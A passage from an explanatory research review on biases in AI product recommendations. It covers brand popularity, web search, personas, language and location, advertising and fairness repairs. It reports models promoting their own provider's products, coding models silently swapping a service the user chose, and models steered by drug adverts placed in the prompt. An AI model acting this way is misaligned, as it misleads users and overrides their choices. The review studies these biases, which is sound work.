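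Judges rated only half of the pairs, so researchers could test the judge explanation directly by training one copy of the same SFT checkpoint on each half. If only the copy trained on judged pairs moved toward specialised brands, the judges would be the likely cause. If both copies moved equally, the judges could not be the whole explanation.

Other habits arise at different stages. *The One-Word Census* (2026) put 96 questions with one-word answers to the same OLMo and Tulu models and measured how closely they agreed with 105 other models. Most of the convergence came at SFT, and later stages changed little. Part of the shift at SFT was the base model learning to answer questions at all. Even so, researchers can't assume that every bias in recommendations enters at DPO just because one did.

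The training method also matters. In experiments with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, *Value Drifts* (2025) found that DPO could strengthen a stance the model already leaned toward, while another method, PPO, largely preserved what the model had learned in SFT. A company that uses PPO may therefore not produce the shift Parikh found.

No published experiment has traced the tendency to recommend AI in this way. Trabelsi and colleagues mention an anonymous 2026 paper, *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?*, as concurrent work on where that tendency comes from. They suggest that post-training rewards answers that favour AI, which researchers could test with OLMo's checkpoints. If AI's inclusion rate were already as high before post-training as after it, the suggestion would be wrong for OLMo.

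### Predicting a change from the training data

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) studies how the values that OLMo 3 7B expresses change during post-training. A model that expresses different values doesn't necessarily make different recommendations. For example, one that puts more weight on "luxury" in its answers may not suggest more expensive kettles. The method could still be useful for studying recommendations, because it predicts the effect of training data without running the training.

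The researchers asked each checkpoint 43,960 questions, as they explain in a longer account, *Where do LLM values come from*. Each question set two of 265 values against each other, and a language model scored how strongly the answer favoured each one. The researchers used these scores to rank the values at every stage. Most of the change in the rankings came during SFT and DPO, with values related to safety rising during SFT and falling during DPO.

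To predict the changes during DPO, they took the hidden states for the preferred and the rejected answer in each pair and subtracted one from the other. They averaged these differences over the dataset and compared the average with a vector for each value:

predicted change in v = mean(h_preferred − h_rejected) · v

Here h is the hidden state for an answer, and v is the vector for the value, which was derived from example answers. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.74.

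That is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the change came from DPO making OLMo refuse fewer requests. For some values, such as respect for intellectual property, the strongest possible answer was often a refusal, so these values fell together when refusals became rarer. The method may have detected little more than the drop in refusals. A study of recommendations could make a similar mistake. If DPO made answers longer and more detailed, specialised brands might appear more often only because long answers have room for them.

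Researchers can also trace a change in a model's behavior back to individual training examples. Ai2 (2026) describes how the company Goodfire investigated why DPO made OLMo more willing to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of the effect to training pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one discouraged the request, then tested changes to the data. It also found effects nobody had thought to test for, including a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

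Parikh's counts show that searching the preference data for brand names would find almost nothing. A method based on hidden states might do better. Sun and colleagues found that training on faulty computer code reduced some of a model's safety-related values. Comparing the meaning of the texts didn't predict this change, but hidden states predicted it moderately well. For brands, a researcher could derive a vector from answers that recommend specialised brands and answers that recommend market leaders. The researcher could then find the preference pairs that align most strongly with this vector and retrain the model without them. If this removed the specialised brands' gain, but removing an equal number of random pairs did not, the selected pairs would be part of the cause.

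### Open-weight models as measuring tools

An open-weight model can also help researchers measure other models. For the salary test in the pro-AI study, Trabelsi and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B to label every job title. Using only the title, the model scored each job from 0 to 100 for how clearly the work concerned AI. The researchers counted titles scoring at least 70 as AI jobs and those scoring at most 30 as other jobs, and excluded the rest. Because the checkpoint is fixed, another team can label new titles with the same model and instructions.

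An expert who couldn't see the labels then classified 200 of the titles and agreed with Qwen on 190, or 95%. Given the sample size, the true rate of agreement is probably between 91% and 97%. The expert rejected nine of the 100 AI labels but only one of the 100 others.

If the expert is right and Qwen's labelling errors are random, the errors make the measured bias too small. The group labelled AI would contain 91% AI jobs and the other group 1%, so the measured difference would be 0.91 − 0.01 = 0.90 of the true one, and the published 7.52 points would correspond to about 8.4. But the errors may not be random, because Qwen may have mislabelled jobs whose titles merely sound like AI, and other models may overestimate the salaries for those jobs for the same reason. Repeating the analysis with labels from several experts would show whether the errors affect the result in this way.

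Qwen3.6-27B, which labelled the jobs, was also one of the 11 models whose salary estimates the study tested. Excluding it changed the estimated bias from 7.52 to 7.71 points, so the result doesn't depend on including the model that did the labelling. This check can't detect errors in the labels, because it leaves them unchanged.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) notes that not every open-weight model has a public version from just after SFT, so the researchers made their own. They used the same Qwen model to remove public example answers that touched on any of 66 values, then trained base models on the rest. These substitutes are useful for experiments, but they can't show what happened in the original company's training.

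### Secret data, hardware and altered copies

Most open-weight releases don't include the training data, so researchers can measure a preference in them but can't trace it to its source. Only a few models are fully open. In *Studying how models learn*, Minjoon Seo, one of the researchers who inserted the new facts, calls OLMo the only sufficiently good model with public data and intermediate checkpoints, but this is now an overstatement because Ettinger and colleagues also list Marin, Apertus and K2-V2 as fully open. These models are less capable than the ones most people use, and a preference that comes from DPO in OLMo could have a different source in a larger model.

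The resources a researcher needs depend on the question. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes of memory in a 16-bit format, so a researcher can read its choice probabilities on one good graphics card. Searching the training data takes much more. Mozafari and colleagues needed about 100 terabytes of storage and ran 16 large computers for a week to index the text. Most universities lack the resources to repeat the whole of training. Training the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 took about 56 days on up to 1,024 chips, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Post-training took only about nine of those days, so experiments on preference data cost much less than experiments on pretraining text.

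Limited hardware also leads researchers to use compressed copies. The compressed copy of Qwen3-235B in the January pro-AI study took up about 235 gigabytes. The usual 16-bit version would need 470, more than the memory of the two chips that Trabelsi and colleagues used. Compression rounds the parameters, which can change the answer when two options are nearly tied. Before relying on a compressed copy, a researcher can rent larger hardware for a few hours, run a sample of the questions on the original, and compare the log-odds. A file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, can confirm that two teams have the same copy. Researchers can't do either check on a hosted model whose files they can't see.

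## Testing the products people use: web search, location, advertising and the provider's own interest

When someone asks ChatGPT which kettle to buy, the app adds instructions from OpenAI to the question, and it may add details from earlier conversations, the user's general location and text from web pages. OpenAI may also show an advertisement below the reply. A researcher who sends the same question to a downloaded model, or to a closed one through its API, tests the model without most of these additions.

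### What a product adds to the model

The hidden instructions, called the system prompt, can tell the model what its name is, how to write and which products to favour. In earlier experiments, such instructions steered recommendations toward sponsored products, and *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated those experiments with 12 models. Someone testing a model through its API writes the system prompt or leaves it out, as Monaco and colleagues did, so the results don't include the effect of the company's own instructions.

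Recommendations can also depend on stored details about the user. An app with memory could suggest a cheap kettle to someone who mentioned a tight budget a month ago, but an API request has no such history unless the researcher supplies one. The researcher also has to supply the user's location, which an app may already have.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected 1,536 answers from Google's AI Overviews and from ChatGPT and Gemini, using both the chatbots and their APIs. They concluded that researchers cannot assume API answers match the advice consumers see. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* argues that evaluations should therefore cover the whole configured product, not only the model.

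Testing the app has the opposite weakness. The answers are realistic, but if Alder appears in 60% of them, the researcher can't tell whether the model, the search results or the system prompt is responsible. With an open-weight model, a researcher can build a simple product and add one part at a time. If Alder's inclusion rate is 30% for the bare model, 32% with a system prompt and 60% once the model also receives a fixed set of web pages, the pages account for most of the increase. This shows the effect each part can have, but not the size of that effect in ChatGPT, because OpenAI's system prompt and search system are different.

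### Popular brands with and without web search

A model has brand popularity bias if it recommends widely known brands more often than others. Web search might reduce this bias by finding small brands missing from the model's memory. Monaco and colleagues tested this in their Study 1, using the search tools that three companies offer through their APIs.

They started from phrases that people in Italy type into Google, excluding any that named a brand, and had a language model turn each into a question. One asked which motorbike insurance to choose. There were 20 questions in each of four sectors: insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar answered each question on its own and after each of three personas, with search on and off:

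80 questions × 4 versions × 2 search settings × 10 repeats × 3 models = 19,200 answers

The analysis covered 1,176 brands that at least one model had named five or more times in a sector. The researchers measured each brand's popularity by the average number of monthly Google searches for its name in Italy. With web search on, brands in the most popular fifth appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand, depending on the model and whether the researchers counted mentions in the answer or citations of the brand's website.

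To summarise the relationship in one number, they fitted a straight line:

mention rate = a + b × log₁₀(1 + monthly searches)

The slope, b, is how many percentage points the mention rate rises when a brand has ten times as many monthly searches. It was 0.87 without web search and 0.89 with it. At a slope of 0.87, a brand with 100,000 monthly searches would appear in about 1.7 more answers out of 100 than a brand with 1,000.

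This advantage seems small because the rate counts every answer in a sector. A treadmill maker has no place in an answer about tennis rackets, so even the leading treadmill brand has a low rate. The most popular fifth of brands averaged only 1.2% to 5.3%, depending on the model. The slope rises to about 1.6 if each model's analysis includes only the brands that model named at least ten times.

Some of the slope may reflect the range of products that popular brands sell. Adidas makes trekking shoes and padel rackets, so it suits more of the sport questions than a specialist brand does. Comparing two brands only on questions about products both sell would remove this advantage. Popular brands may also sell better products, which is why the researchers tested brand names separately on pages with equal content.

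### Why search left the slope almost unchanged

The average difference between the slopes with and without search was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.07), but individual slopes changed in both directions. In insurance, search raised GPT's slope from 0.71 to 1.52 and Perplexity's from 0.06 to 0.97. Without search, Perplexity had almost never named an insurer, so it had little popularity bias to measure. In sport, search lowered Perplexity's slope from 0.79 to 0.45.

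Gemini's results include many answers where it could have searched but didn't. When it did search, its slope was 0.95, compared with 1.34 with search off. Searching might help smaller brands, or Gemini might tend to search on questions where smaller brands do well anyway. A researcher could find out by requiring a search for a random half of the questions.

Monaco and colleagues think that popular brands enter the answer through the model's memory even when the model searches the web. GPT's first queries provide some evidence, since GPT wrote them before it had received any results. Among the travel brands GPT mentioned, 45% of those in the most popular fifth were in its first query, compared with 7% of those in the least popular fifth. In insurance the figures were 8% and 1%, so memory cannot have influenced those answers much through the first query.

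Web pages may also favour popular brands. With GPT and Perplexity, more than 95% of the brands in the answers also appeared on at least one page the search returned. When two answers to the same question came from similar search queries, they tended to name similar brands, even after the researchers removed brand names from the queries before comparing them. Search therefore seems to affect which brands a model names. If the pages favour popular brands about as much as the model's memory does, the names can change while the slope stays the same.

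Counting the brands on the retrieved pages would help separate the two explanations. The web could account for the slope if popular brands dominated the pages as much as they dominated the answers. If they were less dominant on the pages, the model would be favouring them when it chose which brands to recommend. With an open-weight model, a researcher could also supply pages that mention every brand equally often and measure how much of the slope remained.

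### What details about the buyer change

Adding a persona weakened the link with popularity. The basic persona for sport, for example, was a parent of young children who had recently started exercising and wanted to spend as little as possible. One variant changed the persona's attitude to price, and the other changed their life stage or experience. The slope was 0.98 without a persona, 0.80 with the basic persona, 0.85 with the price variant and 0.89 with the life stage or experience variant. The difference between 0.89 and 0.98 was not significant.

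Monaco and colleagues suggest that a persona makes the request more specific, so the model has to match brands to a budget instead of listing the best-known names. The search queries are consistent with this explanation. Except in insurance, at least 86% of answers for low-budget personas involved a query that included a word about price, compared with at most 46% of answers without a persona. But every persona included a sentence about price, so the study can't show what effect the other details would have alone.

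The effect also varied between models. The price variant for insurance described a parent who would gladly pay more for quality. It raised GPT's slope from 0.91 to 1.59 but lowered Gemini's from 3.56 to 2.22.

Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, measured how much the list of brands changes from one buyer to another. They put questions such as "best CRM software" (software for managing customer relationships) to GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with web search. Each question followed one of ten personas, such as the founder of a one-person company or a purchasing executive at a large one. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 2,000 runs, and calculated the Jaccard overlap between the sets of recommended brands:

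| Model | Same persona | Different personas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 0.467 | 0.346 | −0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high reasoning | 0.505 | 0.343 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 0.424 | 0.222 | −0.20 |

All three differences are statistically significant. But Claude answered only four of the eight questions, and its confidence interval overlaps that of GPT at high reasoning, so there is no good evidence that Claude adapts more than GPT.

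The two columns of overlaps are not quite comparable. For the same persona, the researchers compared the brands from five runs with the brands from the other five. For different personas, they compared all ten runs for one persona with all ten for another. Ten runs pick up more of the rarely named brands than five do, which can change the overlap even if the persona has no effect. Using groups of five in both comparisons would solve the problem.

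Jack and colleagues also report that changing the persona replaced 20% to 29% of the leading brands but up to 75% of the mid-sized ones. They give no comparable percentages for when the persona stays the same. The 75% comes from GPT at high reasoning, where two sets of brands for the same persona differed by about half, so much of the change among mid-sized brands might happen without a change of persona.

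Most of these personas also differed in ways that should affect the answer. A finance manager in Germany needs software that handles German accounts, and a large company needs features that a lone founder doesn't. The results show that stored details can change a recommendation considerably, but they don't show that the changes are unfair. The researchers work for the company Unusual, and their paper advises brands to produce separate content for each type of buyer, which makes sense only if the effect is large.

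### Separating language from location

People in Oslo usually ask questions in Norwegian, so a study of ordinary users can't easily tell whether the language or the place affects the answer. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, varied the two separately. On 29 and 30 August 2026, he asked ChatGPT about accounting software for freelancers through internet connections in Berlin, Oslo, Istanbul and Tallinn. He did not log in, and asked each version of the question six times. The table gives a leading local supplier for each city and the number of runs in which ChatGPT named it:

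| Connection | Local supplier | Asked in English | Asked in the official language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Lexware | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Oslo | Fiken | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Istanbul | Paraşüt | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Tallinn | Merit Aktiva | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

FreshBooks, which Żatuchin counts as a global product, appeared in every English run, but only one of the 24 runs in the official languages included a global product.

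To measure the effect of location, Żatuchin asked in Turkish from Berlin. ChatGPT replied in Turkish but named the German supplier Lexware in five of six runs and the Turkish supplier Paraşüt in one. When he asked in Russian from Tallinn, it named an Estonian supplier in four of six runs, a global one in all six and a Russian one in none. The location thus determined which country's suppliers ChatGPT treated as local, and the language strongly affected whether it named any of them. Żatuchin calls the effect of language a gate, but the English results from Berlin show that asking in a foreign language does not always keep local suppliers out.

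Recommendations of accounting software are easier to judge than those of most products, because the software has to comply with national tax rules. Two of the six English answers in Tallinn mentioned that the user was in Estonia and that a locally focused system would suit Estonian tax and invoicing rules better than an American one. Both then listed five global products and no Estonian one, which contradicted their own advice.

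The same experiment with project management software found no effect of language. In every city, ChatGPT named only global products such as Asana, although Germany has several local suppliers. Żatuchin suggests that local suppliers appear when a product is subject to national rules. But the experiment used only one question about each type of software, and it is equally possible that global brands dominate what people write about project management. Testing a product with strong local suppliers but no national rules would help decide between these explanations.

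Żatuchin also sent six questions through OpenAI's API. With web search on or off, the top recommendation changed between identical runs for four of the six, the same number as in the app. But his API requests included no location, and asking in English produced answers suited to the United States. Monaco and colleagues, who also used APIs, set the location to Rome. A difference between an app's answers and an API's could therefore come from a missing location rather than from the model.

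These results affect how to interpret English-only studies. Rienecker and colleagues asked in English from Sweden and found a large tilt toward American brands, which might have been smaller if they had asked in Swedish. But Żatuchin's samples are small. If one product comes first 90% of the time, it has a 53% chance of coming first in all six runs, so six identical results don't show that an answer is stable. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of brand visibility in AI answers, but he has published the records of all the runs, so others can check his counts.

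### When a model recommends its own company

An assistant's provider has an interest in the answer when a user asks which AI model to use. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) studied how models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rank their own companies' products against competitors'. Their prompts covered coding, mathematics, scientific reasoning, general knowledge and operational tasks. They compared the rankings with performance benchmarks, so a model that ranked its own company's product first did not count as biased if that product had the best results.

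The models placed their own companies' products an average of 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified, and the effect was strongest for OpenAI. A product that deserved second place would gain 0.2 positions on average if it came first in one ranking out of five and second in the rest. This difference is small, but it could decide many recommendations between products that perform almost equally well.

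Benchmarks leave out some things that matter to users, such as price and ease of use. If Claude is especially easy to use, Anthropic's model could rank it above its benchmark position for a good reason, but then OpenAI's and Google's models should too. Comparing how the three companies' models rank the same product would therefore help separate self-promotion from merit. Parikh made this kind of comparison and found that Anthropic's models named Claude far more often than other companies' models did.

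The choice between app and API may matter because of the system prompt. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports five studies with about 20,000 queries to four widely used models. The models associated positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives much more than with those of competitors. This preference vanished when the researchers used APIs, where the models often failed to identify themselves. When the researchers told a model it was a particular model, even falsely, it favoured that model.

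An API test without a system prompt could therefore miss self-promotion that appears in the app. But these results are word associations, which Kamruzzaman and colleagues found to be a poor guide to recommendations. A researcher could test recommendations directly by giving one open-weight model several system prompts that differ only in the name and maker they assign to it, then asking it which assistant to use. Because the parameters stay the same, any consistent difference in the answers would come from the assigned identity.

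A model that favours a provider can also override a choice the user has already made. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* summarises a study of seven models that write code. The models consistently preferred certain providers and sometimes silently replaced a service the user had specified. This is a clearer fault than ranking a product slightly too high, because the user had not asked for a recommendation.

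### A drug advertisement inside the prompt

An advertisement can influence a model if its text is in the prompt. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested this with 12 models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, in a paper published in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 11 November 2026. According to *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026), the models chose a treatment for each of 33 cases written by physicians. Some prompts included a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement immediately before the case, and others had no advertisement. The patient's details and the treatment options stayed the same.

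The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In four cases, the share rose from 0% to 100%. Because the effect varied so much between cases, the average depends on which 33 cases the researchers used, even with 258,559 responses.

The change was often from one clinically appropriate treatment to another. The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. This fits the pattern in tests of brands and endorsements, where an irrelevant cue has the most influence when the options are close in quality. The bias is also hard to notice because each answer looks sensible by itself. In a sample of free-text responses, only 29.9% mentioned the advertisement, although more repeated its claims.

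The test compared an advertisement with no added text, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the advertising claims. Mentioning a drug just before the case might alone make a model more likely to choose it. A neutral paragraph of the same length about the same drug would be a suitable control. If it had the same effect as the advertisement, labelling text as advertising would do little good, because any mention of a drug could shift the choice.

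### How OpenAI separates advertisements from answers

By default, the model in ChatGPT cannot see the advertisements, so the drug experiment doesn't show that they affect its answers. As of late October 2026, OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* states that advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" its responses. The advertisements are labelled and appear below the answer, though OpenAI is also testing a format that appears while ChatGPT generates an image. Users of the Free and Go plans may see advertisements, but the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans have none.

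The conversation influences which advertisements ChatGPT shows. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), software turns the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers that represent its content, then looks for matching advertisements. A language model also proposes candidate advertisements based on the conversation. If the user allows personalisation, the selection can draw on past chats and stored memories.

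OpenAI has not changed its promise about answers since it began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026, but it has changed other rules. OpenAI said in its original announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), that it would show the most relevant advertiser first. Under the October policy, the order also depends on how much advertisers bid. Southern (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, that the rules had changed four times since March. Some health and finance companies can now advertise, although OpenAI says it doesn't place advertisements near conversations about personal health.

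Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*, reports a preliminary American study by the marketing software company SE Ranking. The study used 50,000 prompts in 20 categories, and ChatGPT showed advertisements for 25% to 30% of the commercial ones. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) lists companies' official positions as of May 2026, when Microsoft and Google had paid advertisements in AI products and Anthropic said that Claude would remain free of them.

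Outsiders can partly test OpenAI's promise because users of the Free plan can switch advertisements off in return for lower usage limits and fewer features. A researcher could randomly assign new accounts to either setting, ask them the same questions using only features available in both, and record which brands advertise. If those brands appeared more often in the answers of accounts with advertisements, the separation between advertisements and answers would have failed.

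This test would miss an influence that reaches every account, for example through training that rewards answers favourable to advertisers. To look for that, a researcher could track how often ChatGPT recommends a brand before and after the brand starts advertising, and compare the change with that of similar brands that don't advertise. Even then, the brand might start advertising just as it launches a well-reviewed product, and ChatGPT could recommend the brand more often because web search picks up the reviews.

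A user who selects "Ask ChatGPT" on an advertisement shares it with the model and can ask questions about it. OpenAI says that advertisers don't influence these answers either. But the text of the advertisement becomes part of the prompt, as in the drug experiment, so it could affect a recommendation without further action by the advertiser. Researchers could test this by asking ChatGPT to compare several products with and without sharing the advertisement.

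### Whether people follow biased recommendations

There is little direct evidence on whether biased recommendations change what people buy. The most relevant randomised experiments are in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) attributes this work to Salvi and colleagues and describes two preregistered experiments with 2,012 participants in total. The participants chose an e-book. The researchers had picked one in five of the books at random to be sponsored, so people who ignored sponsorship would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

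When a traditional search page gave books sponsored placement, participants chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, which was not significantly more than chance. The share was much higher when a chatbot tried to persuade participants. Even among those warned that the chatbot would promote certain products, more than half chose a sponsored one.

Participants could then keep the book or exchange it for $1. Those the chatbot had persuaded were not significantly less likely to keep it than those who had used the search page. They may have come to want the book, or a dollar may have been too little to make them reconsider. The sponsored books were chosen at random and were probably about as good as the others, so the experiments can't show how often people would choose a worse product because a chatbot recommended it.

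The chatbots in these experiments also had instructions to persuade, whereas researchers have measured most recommendation biases without such instructions. A model that lists Alder first among five kettles may have much less influence than one that argues for it. Assistants also differ in how firmly they recommend products. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference, such as which phone it would buy, in 79% of the answers in which it recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. If people are more likely to follow a stated preference than a list, the same bias could affect more purchases through ChatGPT than through Gemini.

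A researcher could measure this by showing shoppers the same five kettles in random order, with or without a sentence from the assistant recommending one of them, chosen at random. Comparing how often shoppers choose the first kettle and the recommended kettle would separate the effect of rank from that of the recommendation. In medicine, a doctor may also overrule the chatbot before its recommendation affects a patient. The Mount Sinai researchers did not examine whether the changes they found affected prescriptions or patients' decisions.

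## Reducing a bias and checking that the repair works

Suppose a shop finds that its assistant ranks Alder's kettles too high. It could tell the model to ignore brand names, give it test results for every kettle, or reorder its lists afterwards. It could also train the model further on fair rankings, or edit the hidden states while the model reads about the kettles. Which of these repairs are possible depends on who controls the model:

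| Where the repair acts | User of an app | Company using a closed model | Holder of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Own messages only | Yes, including the system prompt | Yes |
| Retrieved material | Can paste in facts | Yes, if it controls the search | Yes |
| Order of the output | By hand | Yes | Yes |
| Further training | No | Only if the provider offers it | Yes |
| Hidden states | No | No | Yes |

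The provider of a closed model can apply all five, but outsiders can judge only the results.

### Supplying facts and giving instructions

Adding missing facts to product descriptions may be enough. Chu and Hou conclude in *Incumbent Advantage* that the real barrier to new brands is a lack of distinguishing information. A shop that adds measured boiling times and failure rates to every description might need no other repair. But adding facts can't help when the products are equally good, and sellers can invent facts.

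Telling a model to ignore a bias is less reliable. Khan and colleagues, for example, found that telling models not to favour any news source barely reduced their preferences. Instructions can also have side effects. Tang and colleagues wrote a system prompt to warn the model about brand names, expert endorsements, popularity and list position. One of its rules is not to treat system messages as binding, which could weaken a shop's other instructions, including the warnings about bias.

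### Which biases a prompt can shift in a social media feed

Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization by Default*, tested how prompts affect the posts that models select for a feed. They gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 posts at a time from X, Bluesky or Reddit and asked for the top ten. One line of the prompt varied. It asked for posts that were interesting, popular, engaging, informative or likely to start a debate, or it just said "Rank these posts." Each of the 54 combinations of model, platform and prompt ran 100 times. (The paper counts 540,000 selections, but that is the number of posts shown. The models selected 54,000.)

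The posts selected were compared with the full set on offer. Software scored each post from 0 to 1 for toxicity. Asking for engaging posts raised the average score by 0.095, while asking for informative ones lowered it by 0.087. Asking for debate raised a similar score for polarising content by 0.231, and asking only for a ranking raised it by 0.208, so a prompt without a stated aim is not a neutral starting point. Asking for popular or generally interesting posts nearly removed the bias towards polarising content, with an average rise of about 0.02, although according to the abstract polarisation was amplified in all configurations.

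On X, the models also selected too many posts by left-leaning authors. These authors wrote 17.9% of the posts on offer, but their share of the selected posts was 16.7 percentage points higher when the prompt asked for debate and 14.4 points higher when it only asked for a ranking. The difference was close to zero when the prompt asked for popular posts. Pagan and colleagues conclude that prompts can shift content biases but are not enough to make the selection fair to different groups of authors. However, none of their six prompts asked for political balance, the most obvious instruction to test. The request for popular posts removed the excess by changing the task, so it doesn't help someone who wants informative posts.

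The models never saw who wrote a post, so the political tilt must come from the text, and hiding the authors' names would not reduce it. With the plain ranking prompt, the share of news posts on X rose by 35 percentage points. If the left-leaning authors in this dataset wrote more about the news, a preference for news could produce much of the tilt. Comparing posts on the same topic would test this explanation. The X posts also came from only 279 authors, and a few prolific ones could strongly influence the results, so the confidence intervals should be calculated by resampling authors rather than individual posts.

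### Recommending physicists with LLMScholarBench

*Whose Name Comes Up?* (Espín-Noboa and Méndez, 2026) compared several repairs on one task, recommending experts in physics. Its benchmark, LLMScholarBench, includes requests for the top five or top 100 physicists, for experts in a certain field or decade, for early-career or senior researchers, and for people similar to a named person. The researchers ran the prompts on 22 models, usually twice a day for a month, and checked the names against a list of people who had published in the American Physical Society's journals.

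The benchmark has nine measures. Five concern technical quality: refusals, usable lists, duplicate names, consistency over time, and factuality, which is the share of names that match a real author. The other four describe the people recommended: how closely they are connected through joint papers, how similar their careers are, how diverse they are, and parity. Diversity is highest when every group has an equal share of the list. Parity is highest when each group's share of the list, p, equals its share of the authors in the database, q:

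parity = 1 − ½ Σ |p − q|

Suppose 80% of the authors are men and 20% are women. A list of 95 men and five women has a parity of 0.85. A list of 50 men and 50 women has the highest possible gender diversity, but a parity of only 0.70. A repair can therefore succeed by one measure and fail by the other, so the researcher has to decide which measure represents an unbiased list.

Espín-Noboa and Méndez count 20 of the models as open-weight and only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro as closed. But Grok 4 Fast and Mistral Medium 3 appear to be closed too, since the study lists their sizes as unknown and reached them through their own developers. The table moves these two to the closed group and averages the published results for each model before any repair:

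| Models | Number | Usable lists | Factuality | Gender parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, under 10 billion parameters | 2 | 76% | 83% | 0.64 |
| Open-weight, 10 to 50 billion | 7 | 81% | 79% | 0.64 |
| Open-weight, 50 to 400 billion | 5 | 86% | 79% | 0.62 |
| Open-weight, 400 billion or more | 4 | 85% | 87% | 0.63 |
| Closed | 4 | 79% | 88% | 0.66 |

Size made little difference to parity. The largest open-weight models scored high in factuality because of two DeepSeek models, at 93% and 91%; the two Llama models in that group scored 84% and 81%. With the original grouping, closed models scored 9 points higher than open-weight ones in factuality and 11 points lower in usable lists. Moving the two models reduces these gaps to 7 and 4 points.

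Raising the temperature was not a useful repair. It barely changed the mix of people, and it made the lists less consistent and less often usable.

Espín-Noboa and Méndez found that adding instructions about representation to the request for 100 physicists did change the mix of names. Asking for equal numbers by gender raised gender diversity but changed gender parity little, and more of the names did not match a real author. Factuality was lowest when the prompt asked only for women, only for Black physicists, or only for people with few citations. A general request for diversity improved the gender mix but did not reliably improve the mix of ethnicities or of more and less prominent researchers.

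Some of the names missing from the database may belong to real people. The database ends in 2020 and covers one society's journals, so a physicist who first published there in 2022 would count as invented. Newer researchers probably include more women and more people with few citations, in which case the test overcounts invented names for these requests. Checking a sample of the missing names by hand would show by how much.

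The researchers tested web search only on the two Gemini models. Search improved technical quality according to the paper's summary, but the gain in factuality was small, and the share of usable lists usually fell. About 90% of the names these models gave were already real without search, which left little room for improvement. A model like Qwen3-30B, with 63% real names, might gain much more. Search also reduced gender and ethnic diversity, possibly because senior researchers and those in rich countries are easier to find online. Combining search with the diversity instructions gave smaller gains in diversity and parity than the instructions alone, and larger losses in factuality.

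No repair in the study improved both factuality and parity. This does not prove that the two conflict, because every repair left the models' parameters unchanged and none gave the models a list of real physicists to choose from. A university could supply such a list and have the model select only from it, which would prevent invented names whatever mix of physicists the prompt requested.

*Whose Name Comes Up?*, a follow-up by Sanchez-Guzman, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), found that the location in the prompt had the most influence on diversity. Prompts that mentioned South Africa produced less factual lists, while those that mentioned Japan produced factual but homogeneous ones. A repair that works without a stated location might therefore fail once the user gives one.

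### Reordering the list and training the model further

A company can reorder a closed model's answers with ordinary software. To reduce the position effect, it can run the same list in several orders and average the ranks. To help newcomers, it can move a little-known kettle up whenever its score is within two points of the kettle above. This limits the quality a buyer can lose in each swap, provided the scores are accurate. If the model's scores favour Alder, the rule will fail to promote some kettles that it should.

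Reordering also can't add an option that the model never named. The company could ask the model for 20 kettles and show the best five, or add competing kettles from its own catalogue.

Further training can change which options the model names. Someone with open weights could create pairs of answers about kettles that differ only in brand name, and train the model to rank both the same. This training could also change other behaviour. Parikh found that models' brand choices shifted during preference training, even though the training data contained few brand recommendations. A repaired model therefore needs tests on topics that the new training examples did not cover.

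### Editing hidden states

The same information about a person can influence a model's decisions in thousands of different prompts. Researchers can try to remove that influence directly by editing the model's hidden states. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried this on hiring decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, using real IT résumés with names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate.

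With short prompts and an instruction against discrimination, the models showed almost no bias. The researchers then added a real company's name, location and description of its culture. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap in interview rates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. The closed models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. The bias remained when the researchers removed the passages about diversity from Meta's text. The models' written reasons never mentioned race or gender, so reading them would not have revealed the problem.

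These tests all included one of four anti-bias instructions. The bias persisted despite the instructions, but with no test that left them out, we can't tell whether they reduced it.

Karvonen and Marks edited four open-weight models. For race, the procedure at each layer of the model is:

1. Run the model on artificial examples about Black and white people, and average the hidden states for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
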